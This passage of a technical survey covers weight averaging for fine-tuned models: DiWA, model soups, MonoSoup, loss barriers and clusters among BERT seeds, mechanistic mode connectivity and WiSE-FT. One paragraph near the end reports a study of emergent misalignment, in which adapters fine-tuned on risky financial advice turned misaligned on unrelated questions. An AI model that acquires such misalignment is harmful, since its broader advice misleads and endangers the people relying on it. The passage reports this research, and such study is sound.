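Ramé and colleagues call their version of the method Diverse Weight Averaging, or DiWA. It chooses members in the same two ways, which they call "uniform" and "restricted", but it aims to make the members as different as possible while keeping them averageable, because in their formula the error of a weight average falls as the members' predictions become less correlated. Consistent with this, their experiments showed that the more often two members erred on different inputs, the more their average improved on them. Models from separate runs also differed more than snapshots from a single run.

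DiWA requires all runs to start from the same weights, including those of the newly added classifier, and to use hyperparameters from a narrow range. For example, the learning rate could be 0.00001, 0.00003 or 0.00005, whereas the wide range used for comparison extended to about 0.0003.

Ramé and colleagues tested both conditions on OfficeHome, a collection of images of everyday objects in four styles. They trained on clip art, product pictures and photographs, and tested on artworks. Each figure is the accuracy of a combination of 20 models.

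| Classifier's starting weights | Hyperparameter range | Weight average (%) | Ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in every run | Narrow | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| Different in each run | Narrow | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Same in every run | Wide | 56.6 | 64.3 |

Starting each run with a different classifier made the members more diverse, which helped the ensemble and hurt the weight average. Both methods did worse with a wide range of hyperparameters, partly because the individual models were worse, but the weight average declined far more.

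This result matters for averaging over seeds because an ordinary change of seed, as in the 100 BERT runs, also changes the new classifier's starting weights. To build a soup under DiWA's conditions, a developer has to fix those weights and vary only the data order and other randomness during training. The soup then cannot average over the effect of the classifier's starting weights. If they influence which rule a run learns, two soups with different starting classifiers could still follow different rules.

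A developer can avoid random starting weights. With linear probing, for example, the developer first trains only the classifier, on top of the frozen pretrained network, and then starts every run from the result. In DiWA's tests with 20 uniformly averaged models, this raised accuracy on OfficeHome, averaged over its four styles, from 71.0% to 72.1%. Wortsman and colleagues used linear probing for most of their CLIP runs. For BERT and T5, they added no classifier and recast each task as filling in a blank or writing out an answer.

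The DiWA experiments also offer some evidence that averaging weights gives more consistent accuracy than selecting a single run. Ramé and colleagues repeated the test on artworks three times, each with a new training-validation split and 20 new runs. Choosing the run with the best validation accuracy gave 62.9%, with a reported spread of 1.3 points, while averaging the weights of all 20 runs gave 67.3%, with a spread of 0.2 points.

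Three repetitions give only a rough estimate of spread, and the data split changed along with the seeds. All 60 runs probably also started from the same classifier, since averaging them worked well (67.7%). The test therefore leaves out the source of randomness that harmed the weight average most. It also measures general accuracy on a new style of image, and DiWA gave no such benefit on ColoredMNIST, a set of digits where color is a misleading cue.

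### Whether seeds agree after averaging

Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2021), in *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?*, tested whether weight averaging makes seeds behave more alike. They fine-tuned ALBERT, a relative of BERT, to judge whether sentences from movie reviews were positive or negative. They trained with each of ten seeds twice, once normally and once with stochastic weight averaging, which averages snapshots of one network taken at different points in a single run. For the averaged runs, they trained normally for two passes through the data, then continued at a constant learning rate and averaged the weights from the end of each later pass.

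The method improved validation accuracy for seven of the ten seeds. Excluding one seed that did badly with and without it, mean accuracy rose from about 94.6% to 94.8%. The gap between the best and worst of the other nine seeds widened from 0.9 to 1.5 points, though on 872 sentences that increase is only about five answers.

Khurana and colleagues then used CheckList, a method for testing specific abilities with many small, systematically varied examples. Their tests included negated sentences and sentences with the names changed. Error rates mostly fell with averaging. The ordinary models varied most on negations of positive sentences with neutral words in the middle. On this test, averaging reduced errors for most seeds but sharply increased them for two.

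To measure whether the seeds made the same mistakes, Khurana and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a score that is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For errors on the validation set, it rose only from 0.39 to 0.41 with averaging across the nine seeds. An earlier analysis of four seeds, before the researchers added the other five, had shown a much larger rise, from 0.23 to 0.36. Agreement stayed low and hardly changed on most of the CheckList tests. They concluded that the models still had distinct biases after averaging.

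Khurana and colleagues excluded one seed as an outlier, but it matters to anyone concerned with the worst outcome. Its accuracy was 90.8% with normal training and 89.9% with averaging, so averaging did not help. One reason may be that all the snapshots come from one run, with one starting classifier and one random data order. If the model in that run has already learned to rely on a proxy, its later snapshots probably rely on it too. A model soup combines separate runs and might behave differently, but this experiment did not test one.

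### Similar members, or only one

Later work has examined which models are worth averaging. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues merged all 2,415 pairs of the 70 CLIP models using Model Stock, which averages two models and then moves each layer back toward its pretrained weights. The more the two runs' changes to a layer differ in direction, the further that layer moves back. A substantial share of the merged models were worse than the better model of their pair on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. Only some of the pairs whose changes pointed in similar directions improved on both.

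This seems to conflict with DiWA's emphasis on diversity, and with Wortsman and colleagues' finding that averaging helped more when two runs had moved in more different directions. The comparisons differ, though, because Wortsman and colleagues left out the highest learning rates and measured the gain over the two models' average performance, which is easier to beat than the better model. The results are compatible if differences between members help only while the members remain close enough for weight averaging to work.

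Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also built soups by adding only models whose weight changes pointed in a similar direction to those of the current members. These soups performed about as well as greedy soups and needed validation data only to choose the first member. This selection could be harmful when few seeds learn the intended rule, because the runs that learn it might be the ones whose weight changes differ from the rest.

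Their main proposal, MonoSoup, keeps the name but averages no runs at all. It edits a single fine-tuned model, one layer at a time:

1. Subtract the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned weights to obtain the change that fine-tuning made.
2. Break this change into independent directions, ordered by size, with a standard matrix technique called singular value decomposition.
3. Split the directions into a strong group and a weak group, at a point that depends on how evenly the change is spread among them.
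4. Multiply the weak group by a number λ between 0 and 1 and the strong group by 1 − λ, then add both back to the pretrained weights.

λ is larger when fine-tuning has spread its change more evenly over many directions. Both multipliers are at most 1, so the edit can only shrink the change, moving the model back toward its pretrained weights.

MonoSoup helped poor models far more than good ones. It raised the lowest shifted score among the 70 CLIP models from 36.71% to 42.78%, and the highest only from 50.67% to 50.91%. The gap between these two models fell from about 14 points to 8, but the result still depended heavily on the run. The uniform soup of the original pool scored higher than either edited model, at about 51.4%. On Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model fine-tuned in three ways on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, MonoSoup added about 1 point on GSM-Plus, a harder variant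 of a standard set of math word problems. Because MonoSoup uses no other runs, it cannot add a rule that the edited model failed to learn in training, except to the extent that the pretrained model already had it.

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested merging on larger language models in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They used four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each. They merged sets of 2 to 12 versions of the same base model, usually drawing 15 random sets of each size, and measured average accuracy on 16 benchmarks. Their simplest method, task arithmetic, in effect adds the average of the fine-tuned models' weight changes to the base model, so it is nearly the same as a uniform soup.

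Only a quarter of the fine-tuned versions beat their own base model. Merging two versions with task arithmetic beat the base model about half the time, and merging six or more always did, by an average of 0.7 to 1 point. Large merges also beat the best single fine-tuned version for three of the four base models. For the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, one version was unusually strong and no merge matched it. More elaborate merging methods did worse. One that evens out the strength of the different directions of change in the weights averaged more than 5 points below the base models when merging all 12 versions.

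These members differed in their training data and purposes, so the gains do not measure what averaging over seeds would achieve. The larger merges also succeeded more consistently than independent merges would, because any two sets of ten drawn from the same 12 versions share at least eight members.

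## Seeds that settle in different basins

The case for model soups assumes that fine-tuning keeps every run in the pretrained model's basin, as Song and Zheng expect, but most of the evidence for this came from image classifiers. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) tested text classifiers and found that runs differing only in seed can end up in separate basins, and that runs in separate basins tend to follow different rules.

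### Measuring a barrier

To compare two models, Juneja and colleagues moved in steps along the straight line between their parameters and measured the loss at each step. A point on the line is αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, where α runs from 0 to 1, and the point at α = ½ is the soup of the two models. The barrier height, a measure they took from Entezari and colleagues (2021), compares the loss at each point with the same mixture of the two models' own losses, and records the largest excess:

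BH(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [ L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − (αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)) ]

Barrier height can miss a ridge between two low-loss regions. Suppose two models both have a loss of 0.50. Along the straight line between their weights, the loss falls to 0.40, climbs to 0.48 at the midpoint, falls to 0.40 again and returns to 0.50. The barrier height is zero because the loss never exceeds 0.50, even though there is a ridge at the midpoint. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) reports curves like this, with a drop in accuracy at the ridge.

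The convexity gap catches such cases, because it is the largest barrier height on any part of the line:

CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over β and γ of BH(γθ₁ + (1 − γ)θ₂, βθ₁ + (1 − β)θ₂)

In the example, the convexity gap is the 0.08 rise in loss from the low regions to the ridge. If the loss is convex within a basin, every pair of models in that basin has a convexity gap of zero.

### Two clusters of BERT models

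Juneja and colleagues computed the convexity gap for every pair of the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI. Treating the gaps as distances, they then used spectral clustering to sort the models into groups. They computed the gaps only from the loss on MNLI's validation set, so HANS did not affect the grouping. One cluster contained 88 models and the other 12.

| | Larger cluster (88 models) | Smaller cluster (12 models) |
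|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy on MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Mean accuracy on HANS pairs where word overlap misleads | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation on those HANS pairs | 11.0 points | 3.3 points |

Juneja and colleagues took the five best and the five worst models on these HANS pairs and interpolated between them. The MNLI loss stayed low between two good models and between two bad ones, but usually rose between a good model and a bad one.

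Models in the smaller cluster behave as if a sentence were an unordered bag of words, so they rely heavily on the lexical overlap heuristic. Models in the larger cluster are sensitive to sentence structure but rely on the constituent heuristic, which assumes that a premise entails any complete clause or phrase inside it. For example, this heuristic wrongly predicts that "If the dog barked, the cat hid" entails "The dog barked". Models in the smaller cluster tended to do better on pairs where the constituent heuristic fails, probably because a model has to recognize clauses to apply it, but they had not learned the intended rule either.

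Juneja and colleagues considered several other explanations. One was that the worse models sit in sharper minima, where the loss rises quickly when the weights change slightly, but sharpness predicted HANS accuracy much less well than cluster membership did. Another was that the two clusters compute similar functions with their hidden units in different orders. The researchers ran a standard algorithm for matching units and found them already aligned, although the algorithm could have missed a better arrangement.

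The evidence partly supports a third possibility, that the smaller cluster is simply worse at the task. Its mean accuracy is 2.5 standard deviations below the larger cluster's on MNLI, compared with 1.9 on the HANS word-overlap pairs. But the best of its 12 models is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean on those pairs and only 1.0 below it on MNLI, so HANS separates the two clusters more cleanly. General weakness also does not easily explain why the smaller cluster does better on the constituent pairs.

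The difference between the clusters lies mostly near the output. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten of the same BERT models that did best on the HANS word-overlap pairs and the ten that did worst. They then "stitched" models together by feeding the output of one model's early layers into another model's later layers. Stitching two models from the same group barely reduced accuracy on MNLI, wherever the join came. Stitching models from different groups also reduced accuracy only slightly when the join came early, but accuracy dropped significantly when it came after about three quarters of the layers. All the models thus seem to extract similar features from the text but use them differently.

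### Paraphrases and grammar

Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERT models on a second task, Quora Question Pairs, in which a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. They tested the models on PAWS, a set of pairs with rearranged words, such as "Are flights from Paris to Rome cheap?" and "Are flights from Rome to Paris cheap?". The models again formed two clusters, and a model's cluster predicted its performance on PAWS.

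The evidence that these clusters follow different rules is weaker. On a scale from 0 to 1, their mean PAWS scores were 0.436 and 0.424. Scores on ordinary validation questions tracked the convexity gaps more closely than PAWS scores did. Juneja and colleagues concede that sensitivity to word order may not be what separates the two clusters.

On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, 47 of 48 models shared a basin. The exception scored highest of all the models on sentences from unfamiliar linguistics papers, with 0.576 against a mean of 0.537 for the others, where 0 is chance. On familiar material it was no better than average. These runs appear to have differed only in data order, so fixing the classifier's starting weights, as DiWA requires, may not always keep every run in one basin.

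The choice of pretrained model also matters. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with longer pretraining, did much better than BERT on the HANS word-overlap pairs and showed no clear clusters, though the barriers between its runs were about as high. Yang and Park gave the same fine-tuning to ten copies of the small language model Pythia-410M that differed only in pretraining seed. The copies scored between 0.30 and 0.54 on questions that required combining two learned facts. A soup cannot average over differences like these, because its members all start from one pretrained model.

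Newer work on image models still finds a single basin. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) reports low loss along the lines between three CLIP models, each trained on a different tiny set of examples. Points on those lines had a test loss about 0.07 lower, on average, than the better of the two models at the ends of the line.

### How runs become fixed in a cluster

Juneja and colleagues computed the clusters for the paraphrase models at three stages of fine-tuning to test whether a model in the worse cluster only needed more training. Models near the boundary sometimes drifted toward the larger cluster, but those near the center of either cluster moved closer to that center as training went on.

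This suggests a developer could detect early in training which rule a run is heading for. The convexity gap also predicted HANS accuracy when Juneja and colleagues computed it from the training loss alone, so the developer would not need held-out data for the clustering.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) tracked models that could fit their training data with either a rule based on sentence structure or one based on word order. Some seeds settled on one rule, while others kept oscillating between the two, with large swings in out-of-distribution accuracy but stable in-distribution accuracy. If an oscillating run is included in a model soup, the rule it contributes depends partly on when its training stops.

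### Lower loss without better answers

Interpolating between the weights of two models in the word-overlap cluster gave models with substantially lower loss on the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads. Juneja and colleagues infer that this basin contains models that generalize better than the ones training found. If so, averaging the weights of models from this cluster might partly correct their poor generalization.

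But the lower loss did not reliably bring higher accuracy. With two labels, a model that raises its probability for the right label from 1% to 20% cuts its log loss from 4.6 to 1.6 but still answers wrongly. So averaging can make a model less confident in its proxy without changing its answers. For the better models, interpolation improved the HANS loss only slightly.

Moving along a path between the clusters does not produce a better rule either. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between the clusters on which the MNLI loss stays nearly constant but the HANS loss rises to a peak, so low in-distribution loss along a path does not ensure good out-of-distribution behavior.

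### Barriers and mechanisms

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, developed a more general account of why models that follow different rules might be disconnected. They treat each input as the product of independent attributes, such as an object's shape and its background. An intervention changes one attribute and leaves the rest alone. A model is invariant to an intervention if its loss stays the same when that attribute varies. Let I(θ) be the set of interventions to which the model with parameters θ is invariant. Then

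θ₁ and θ₂ are mechanistically similar if I(θ₁) = I(θ₂).

For example, two models can label every training image correctly even though one uses only the background and the other uses only the shape. They are mechanistically dissimilar because the first is invariant to changes of shape and the second to changes of background.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two trained models are not linearly connected, even after reordering their hidden units, they must be mechanistically dissimilar. They tested this on small photographs with an added box whose position indicated the correct label. A network trained with the boxes relied on them, and one trained without them ignored them. Curved paths of low loss connected the two networks, but straight ones did not.

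The formal support is narrower. Lubana and colleagues prove that, in networks with one hidden layer, models that rely on attributes of different complexity cannot be linearly connected. The loss can stay flat between two models only if the same hidden units respond to the same inputs in both, and units that detect a more complex attribute respond to a different share of inputs. The conjecture also requires that models with the same mechanism can always be connected, but this rests on a looser argument and on the experiments.

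The converse of the conjecture does not follow. Lubana and colleagues state that two linearly connected models may still use different mechanisms, for instance if the mechanisms are about equally complex. Two connected models may also share the same proxy. When the researchers took networks that relied on the boxes and fine-tuned them on clean photographs at a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned networks usually stayed linearly connected to the originals and kept relying on the boxes.

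#### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

Lubana and colleagues used this link to build a method for removing a known proxy. Connectivity-based fine-tuning starts from a model that relies on the proxy and minimizes the sum of three terms:

1. The ordinary loss on a small set of clean examples.
2. A barrier term, which picks random points on the line between the current model and the original one and pushes the loss there, measured on examples containing the proxy, up to a fixed level.
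3. An invariance term, which brings the network's average internal response to each class on clean examples close to its response on examples with the proxy.

The table shows results for networks trained first on photographs, 80% of which had an informative box, and then fine-tuned on 2,500 clean photographs. An ideal model would score the same in the first three columns and about 10%, the same as guessing, when the box is right but the photograph shows something else.

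| Method | No box (%) | Informative box (%) | Random box (%) | Informative box, wrong photograph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 69.9 | 98.4 | 15.7 | 90.9 |
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 64.4 | 63.8 | 18.8 | 48.0 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.7 |

The method worked less well on a harder version with 100 classes, where the models still relied partly on the boxes. It also requires the developer to know what the proxy is and to have examples without it.

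Removing one term at a time showed why a barrier alone is not enough. Without the barrier term, the models remained more reliant on the proxy. Without the invariance term, some models learned to choose answers that contradicted the proxy. In one test, a picture of clothing next to each photograph revealed the label. A model that had learned to contradict the proxy scored 71.3% when the clothing was missing and 20.1% when it indicated the right answer. The model had reached a different region of parameter space but still did not follow the intended rule.

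### Soups across clusters and within them

If two seeds settle in different clusters, averaging their weights can produce a model worse than either of them. In the BERT experiments, the loss on MNLI itself rose between clusters, but the loss on HANS did not spike there. Juneja and colleagues suggest that such barriers, in addition to the wide range of learning rates, may help explain why uniform soups did badly on text in Wortsman and colleagues' experiments.

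The chance of mixing clusters grows with the number of members. Two models drawn at random from the 100 BERTs come from different clusters about 21% of the time, and five models include at least one from each about 48% of the time. A uniform soup of all 100 would mix the clusters but lie only 12% of the way from the center of the larger one to the center of the smaller one, so it might avoid the barrier and behave like the models in the larger cluster.

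A greedy soup would probably avoid the barrier too. It starts with the model with the best MNLI accuracy, which is in the larger cluster (the best model in the smaller one scored only about 84.2%), and a candidate from across the barrier would probably fail the validation check. The soup would rely less on word overlap than a model from the smaller cluster, but it would keep the constituent heuristic. The 88 models vary a good deal in how strongly they rely on their cluster's shared proxy, and averaging within a cluster may still even this out.

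A developer could also use the clusters to choose members, but neither the convexity gaps nor the cluster sizes show which cluster is right. On MNLI the larger cluster did better on the word-overlap pairs, while in the grammar task the best model was outside the main group. Choosing correctly requires labeled examples on which the proxy and the intended rule disagree. With such examples a developer could also test each run individually, and clustering would mainly reduce the testing by letting a few models from each cluster stand in for the rest.

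Comparing all pairs of 100 models took 114 GPU-hours, while training the 100 paraphrase models took about 500. Ordinary distance between the parameters sorted the BERT models almost as well and takes far less compute.

### Larger models and adapters

Nobody appears to have repeated this analysis on a large language model, which would mean fine-tuning it with many seeds, clustering the runs by loss barriers, and checking which rule each cluster follows. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of the question.

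*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained 18 models to follow simple rules, such as copying text or applying a cipher, with two seeds per rule. The worst point on the straight line between the two seeds' weights kept a median of 98% of the gain in following the rule, while moving the same distance in a random direction kept none of it. Both seeds had learned the same rule, so the test shows that averaging preserves a shared rule but does not cover seeds that disagree.

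Loss barriers can appear between low-rank adapters. Dold, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. The training loss peaked about halfway along the straight lines between independently trained adapters, and curved paths reduced or avoided the peaks.

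These barriers can appear even between seeds that learned the same rule. An adapter stores its change to a weight matrix as a product of two smaller matrices, B and A. Dold and colleagues interpolated B and A separately, but different factors can give the same product. For example, one adapter might have B = 1 and A = 1 and another B = −1 and A = −1, so both add 1 to the weight. Averaging the factors gives B = 0 and A = 0, which adds nothing. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) makes a similar point about whole transformers, whose components have many symmetries of this kind, which can create a barrier between equivalent models.

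Distance between parameters can mislead in the same way. Ying and colleagues compared adapters from 15 seeds in their brain-activity model. The weight changes pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.026, but the seeds' predictions had a correlation of 0.934. The researchers attribute this to the matrix A, which starts at random and hardly changes in training, so each seed learns nearly the same function with different weights. Averaging such weight changes also shrinks them. If all 15 were the same size, their average would be only about 30% as large as each one, so a soup of these adapters might partly undo the fine-tuning.

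Large models of similar size can differ in whether they are connected. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) found low barriers between separately pretrained Pythia models, even at 6.9 billion parameters, but much higher ones for OLMo-7B. A region can also be a basin for one behavior but not another. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how far a model's weights can move before it loses its abilities. In Mistral, the region in which the model stayed safe was much smaller than the one in which it kept its basic language skills, so two fine-tuned copies could share the larger region while only one remained safe.

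The closest test of whether a harmful generalization has a better-behaved alternative comes from *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned adapters for Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, varying the learning-rate schedule to push the runs toward different minima. They looked for pairs in which the run with the lower training loss was also better aligned on unrelated questions. Such runs were only slightly better aligned, and their advantage shrank as they were tested on more questions, as it would if most of it were noise. The experiment varied the schedule, not the seed, and the runs may have shared one minimum or reached several that all produced misalignment. In either case, a soup of them would have had no clearly better-aligned member to draw on.

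## Interpolating with the pretrained model: WiSE-FT

The members of a model soup all learned from the same fine-tuning data, so they may share its proxies. WiSE-FT brings in a model that never saw those data, the pretrained model itself. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed it because fine-tuning made CLIP more accurate on ImageNet but less accurate on shifted test sets. The method has two steps:

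1. Fine-tune the pretrained model, with weights θ₀, in the usual way to obtain the weights θ₁.
2. Choose a number α between 0 and 1, and average the two sets of weights:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Setting α = 0 gives the pretrained model and α = 1 the fine-tuned one. Trying another value requires no further training.

The pretrained model must already be able to do the task, or θ₀ will have no useful classifier to average. CLIP can label images without fine-tuning by comparing each image with a caption for every class, such as "a photo of a lemon". Wortsman and colleagues used CLIP's embeddings of these captions as the classifier and fine-tuned from there, so its starting weights did not depend on the seed. For pretrained models without such a classifier, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) uses a linear-probed model as the starting point.

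### Accuracy between the two models

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a mid-sized CLIP vision transformer on ImageNet and measured its accuracy at 21 values of α, using the same five shifted test sets as in the model soup experiments.

| α | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifted sets (%) | New photos (%) | Artistic renditions (%) | Photos that earlier models got wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
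| 0 | 68.3 | 58.1 | 61.9 | 77.6 | 49.8 |
| 0.2 | 76.4 | 62.5 | 68.7 | 80.1 | 54.2 |
| 0.35 | 79.7 | 63.4 | 71.5 | 79.9 | 54.3 |
| 0.5 | 81.7 | 63.0 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 52.2 |
| 0.7 | 82.6 | 60.6 | 73.2 | 75.2 | 47.4 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 53.8 | 70.9 | 65.6 | 36.7 |

Moving from the pretrained model to α = 0.35 raises ImageNet accuracy by more than 11 points and shifted accuracy by more than 5. Average shifted accuracy peaks at α = 0.4 (63.5%), while ImageNet accuracy keeps rising until about α = 0.7. Beyond that both fall, and the fully fine-tuned model has the lowest shifted accuracy.

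Under distribution shift, the interpolated models are much more accurate than a weighted average of their parent models' accuracies. At α = 0.35, that weighted average would be only 56.6%. Part of the gain comes from inputs that both parent models get wrong and the interpolated model gets right, as Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) found in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

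Wortsman and colleagues also tried simpler ways of staying near the pretrained model, including a lower learning rate, fewer passes through the data, early stopping, and a penalty on the distance from θ₀. None of these matched WiSE-FT's best combinations of accuracy on ImageNet and under distribution shift. The only method they tested that did was a running average of the weights during training, which is itself a form of weight averaging.

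### Effective robustness

Effective robustness, by which Abe and colleagues judged deep ensembles, is a model's height above the line relating familiar to shifted accuracy:

ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f))

Acc_ref is the accuracy of model f on the reference distribution, here ImageNet, and Acc_shift is its accuracy on the shifted set. β is the line fitted to these two accuracies for many models trained only on the reference data.

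For CLIP, we can compare the effective robustness of the interpolated and fine-tuned models without knowing β. At α = 0.45 the interpolated model scores 81.2% on ImageNet, almost the same as the fine-tuned model's 81.3%, so β predicts nearly the same shifted accuracy for both. Their actual shifted accuracies are 63.3% and 53.8%, so interpolation added about 9.5 points of effective robustness.

Deep ensembles of seeds added almost no effective robustness in the tests by Abe and colleagues. WiSE-FT probably does better because CLIP already had high effective robustness before fine-tuning, and interpolating with the pretrained model recovers some of what fine-tuning removed. In line with this, Wortsman and colleagues averaged the outputs of pretrained CLIP with those of an unrelated image classifier and raised the classifier's accuracy on shifted data from 62.3% to 75.9%, while its ImageNet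 accuracy hardly changed.

### The effect on differences between seeds

The effect of interpolation on seed dependence can be derived, at least approximately. Suppose two seeds produce the fine-tuned weights θₛ and θₜ from the same θ₀. The pretrained part cancels when we subtract one interpolated model from the other:

θₛ(α) − θₜ(α) = α(θₛ − θₜ)

This equation is exact. The next step applies the linear approximation used for soups to the line between the pretrained model and each fine-tuned one, so that averaging weights is the same as averaging outputs:

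f(x; θₛ(α)) = (1 − α) f(x; θ₀) + α f(x; θₛ)

The first term does not depend on the seed, so

variance of f(x; θₛ(α)) across seeds ≈ α² × variance of f(x; θₛ) across seeds

At α = 0.5, the variance of the logits across seeds should fall to a quarter and their standard deviation to half. If a developer also averages M seeds, the variance falls to about α²/M of its original value. Averaging the seeds and then interpolating gives the same weights as interpolating each seed and then averaging.

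Seeds can still give different answers when the variance in their logits is smaller. In a task with two labels, the margin is the logit of the right label minus that of the wrong one, so a positive margin means a right answer. In these invented cases, seed A has a margin of +2, seed B has a margin of −2, and α is 0.5.

| Pretrained margin | Seed A after interpolation | Seed B after interpolation | Answers |
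|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +2.5 | +0.5 | both right |
| 0 | +1 | −1 | still different |
| −3 | −0.5 | −2.5 | both wrong |

The gap between the seeds halves in every row, from 4 to 2, but the seeds agree only when the pretrained model's margin is large enough. A run that disagrees with the pretrained model switches to the pretrained model's answer if (1 − α)|m₀| exceeds α|mₛ|, where m₀ and mₛ are the margins of the pretrained model and the run. Interpolation thus makes seeds consistent by giving them the pretrained model's answers, which may be wrong.

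The derivation's linear step is exact when fine-tuning changes only the classifier, but seeds hardly matter then, because classifiers trained on the same data converge to similar solutions. The derivation also requires every seed to start from the same θ₀, but each of the 100 BERT models began with its own random classifier, so f(x; θ₀) would differ between them.

Direct measurements of how WiSE-FT affects variance across seeds are lacking. Wortsman and colleagues do not report that variance before and after interpolation. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reports WiSE-FT results over three seeds, too few to check whether variance falls as predicted.

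The closest evidence comes from runs with different hyperparameters. Two learning rates gave CLIP models that differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on shifted data. In the model soups paper, Wortsman and colleagues report that such runs, when interpolated with the pretrained model, often trace similar curves of ImageNet accuracy against shifted accuracy, provided they use the same data augmentation. Runs that end far apart can therefore reach similar trade-offs, though perhaps at different values of α. MonoSoup, which also shrinks the change made by fine-tuning, narrowed the gap between the best and worst CLIP runs on shifted data. These results are consistent with the derivation but do not test the factor of α². Anyone who already has models from a few dozen seeds could test it directly without further training.

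### When the pretrained model is the worse guide

Interpolation helps when the pretrained model's behavior is closer to the intended rule, and it can hurt when the model learned the rule during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning CLIP lowered accuracy by 12 points on artistic renditions, where the best α was between 0.2 and 0.3. It raised accuracy by 9 points on newly collected photos, which resemble ImageNet most closely, and the best α there was 0.7.

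The same pattern appears across the pretrained models that Wortsman and colleagues tested. The table gives average accuracy on the five shifted sets, and its last column gives the α that maximized that accuracy.

| Pretrained model | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | Best interpolation (%) | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14, trained on labeled photos | 65.3 | 69.8 | 72.5 | 0.60–0.70 |
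| ALIGN | 74.6 | 75.0 | 78.4 | 0.45–0.55 |
| BASIC-M | 74.5 | 73.2 | 77.4 | 0.45 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 58.1 | 53.8 | 63.5 | 0.40 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 73.3 | 68.6 | 77.4 | 0.35 |
| BASIC-L | 84.1 | 76.3 | 85.0 | 0.10–0.20 |

The more fine-tuning hurt a model on the shifted sets, the smaller its best α. A developer therefore needs to know whether the pretrained or the fine-tuned model does better on unfamiliar inputs, which can't be learned from in-distribution data. For CLIP ViT-B/16, choosing α by ImageNet accuracy alone would give a value between 0.65 and 0.75, and shifted accuracy would be 2 to 4 points lower than with the best α. To choose α for a task like natural language inference, a developer would need labeled pairs on which the word-overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer.

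Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. For their two main CLIP models, this value gave an average of ImageNet and shifted accuracy within 0.4 points of that at the best α. However, α = 0.5 is a poorer choice for very strong pretrained models. With it, BASIC-L scored 83.4% on the shifted sets, below its 84.1% before fine-tuning. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* reports that, for models pretrained by OpenAI or on the LAION-2B collection, the best mixture used very little of the fine-tuned weights and was significantly more robust than an even one.

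At the other extreme, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* reports that α = 1 did significantly better than smaller values on Camelyon, a set of medical images of tissue, so any interpolation toward pretrained CLIP hurt performance there.

But interpolating with a weak pretrained model can still help. On iWildCam, a dataset of animal photos from automatic cameras, pretrained CLIP scored 15.5 out of 100 at new locations and the fine-tuned model scored 39.9, on a measure that weights all species equally. The model at α = 0.5 scored 46.1. Lin and colleagues offer a possible explanation in a simplified theory, in which each model has learned some features that always predict the label and some that predict it only in training. Averaging usually helps because the two models' unreliable features seldom lead to the same wrong prediction. Averaging hurts when one model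 is much weaker, for instance when it has learned no reliable features.

*Generalizing to any diverse distribution* (Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model's average error on any sufficiently varied test distribution is at most its training error plus twice the distance that training moved it from its starting point. This distance is between probability distributions over models. The theorem also assumes that the starting distribution favors no label on any input, so it doesn't cover a pretrained model that already prefers some answers.

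Their experiment on ColoredMNIST shows that staying close to the starting weights can do little to counter a strong proxy. The task has two labels, and color usually indicates the right one in training but the wrong one in the hardest test. Choosing the models that had moved least from their starting weights raised accuracy on that test only from 10.2% to 11.0%, and lowered it from 71.1% to 66.9% on a test where color was a good guide.

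Interpolation can also fail because the fine-tuned model is too far from the pretrained one. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) describes a different fine-tuning method, after which averaging with the pretrained model did not improve accuracy on familiar and shifted data at the same time. The paper's explanation is that the new weights had left the basin that the pretrained model shares with ordinary fine-tuned models.

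### Overconfidence and BANG

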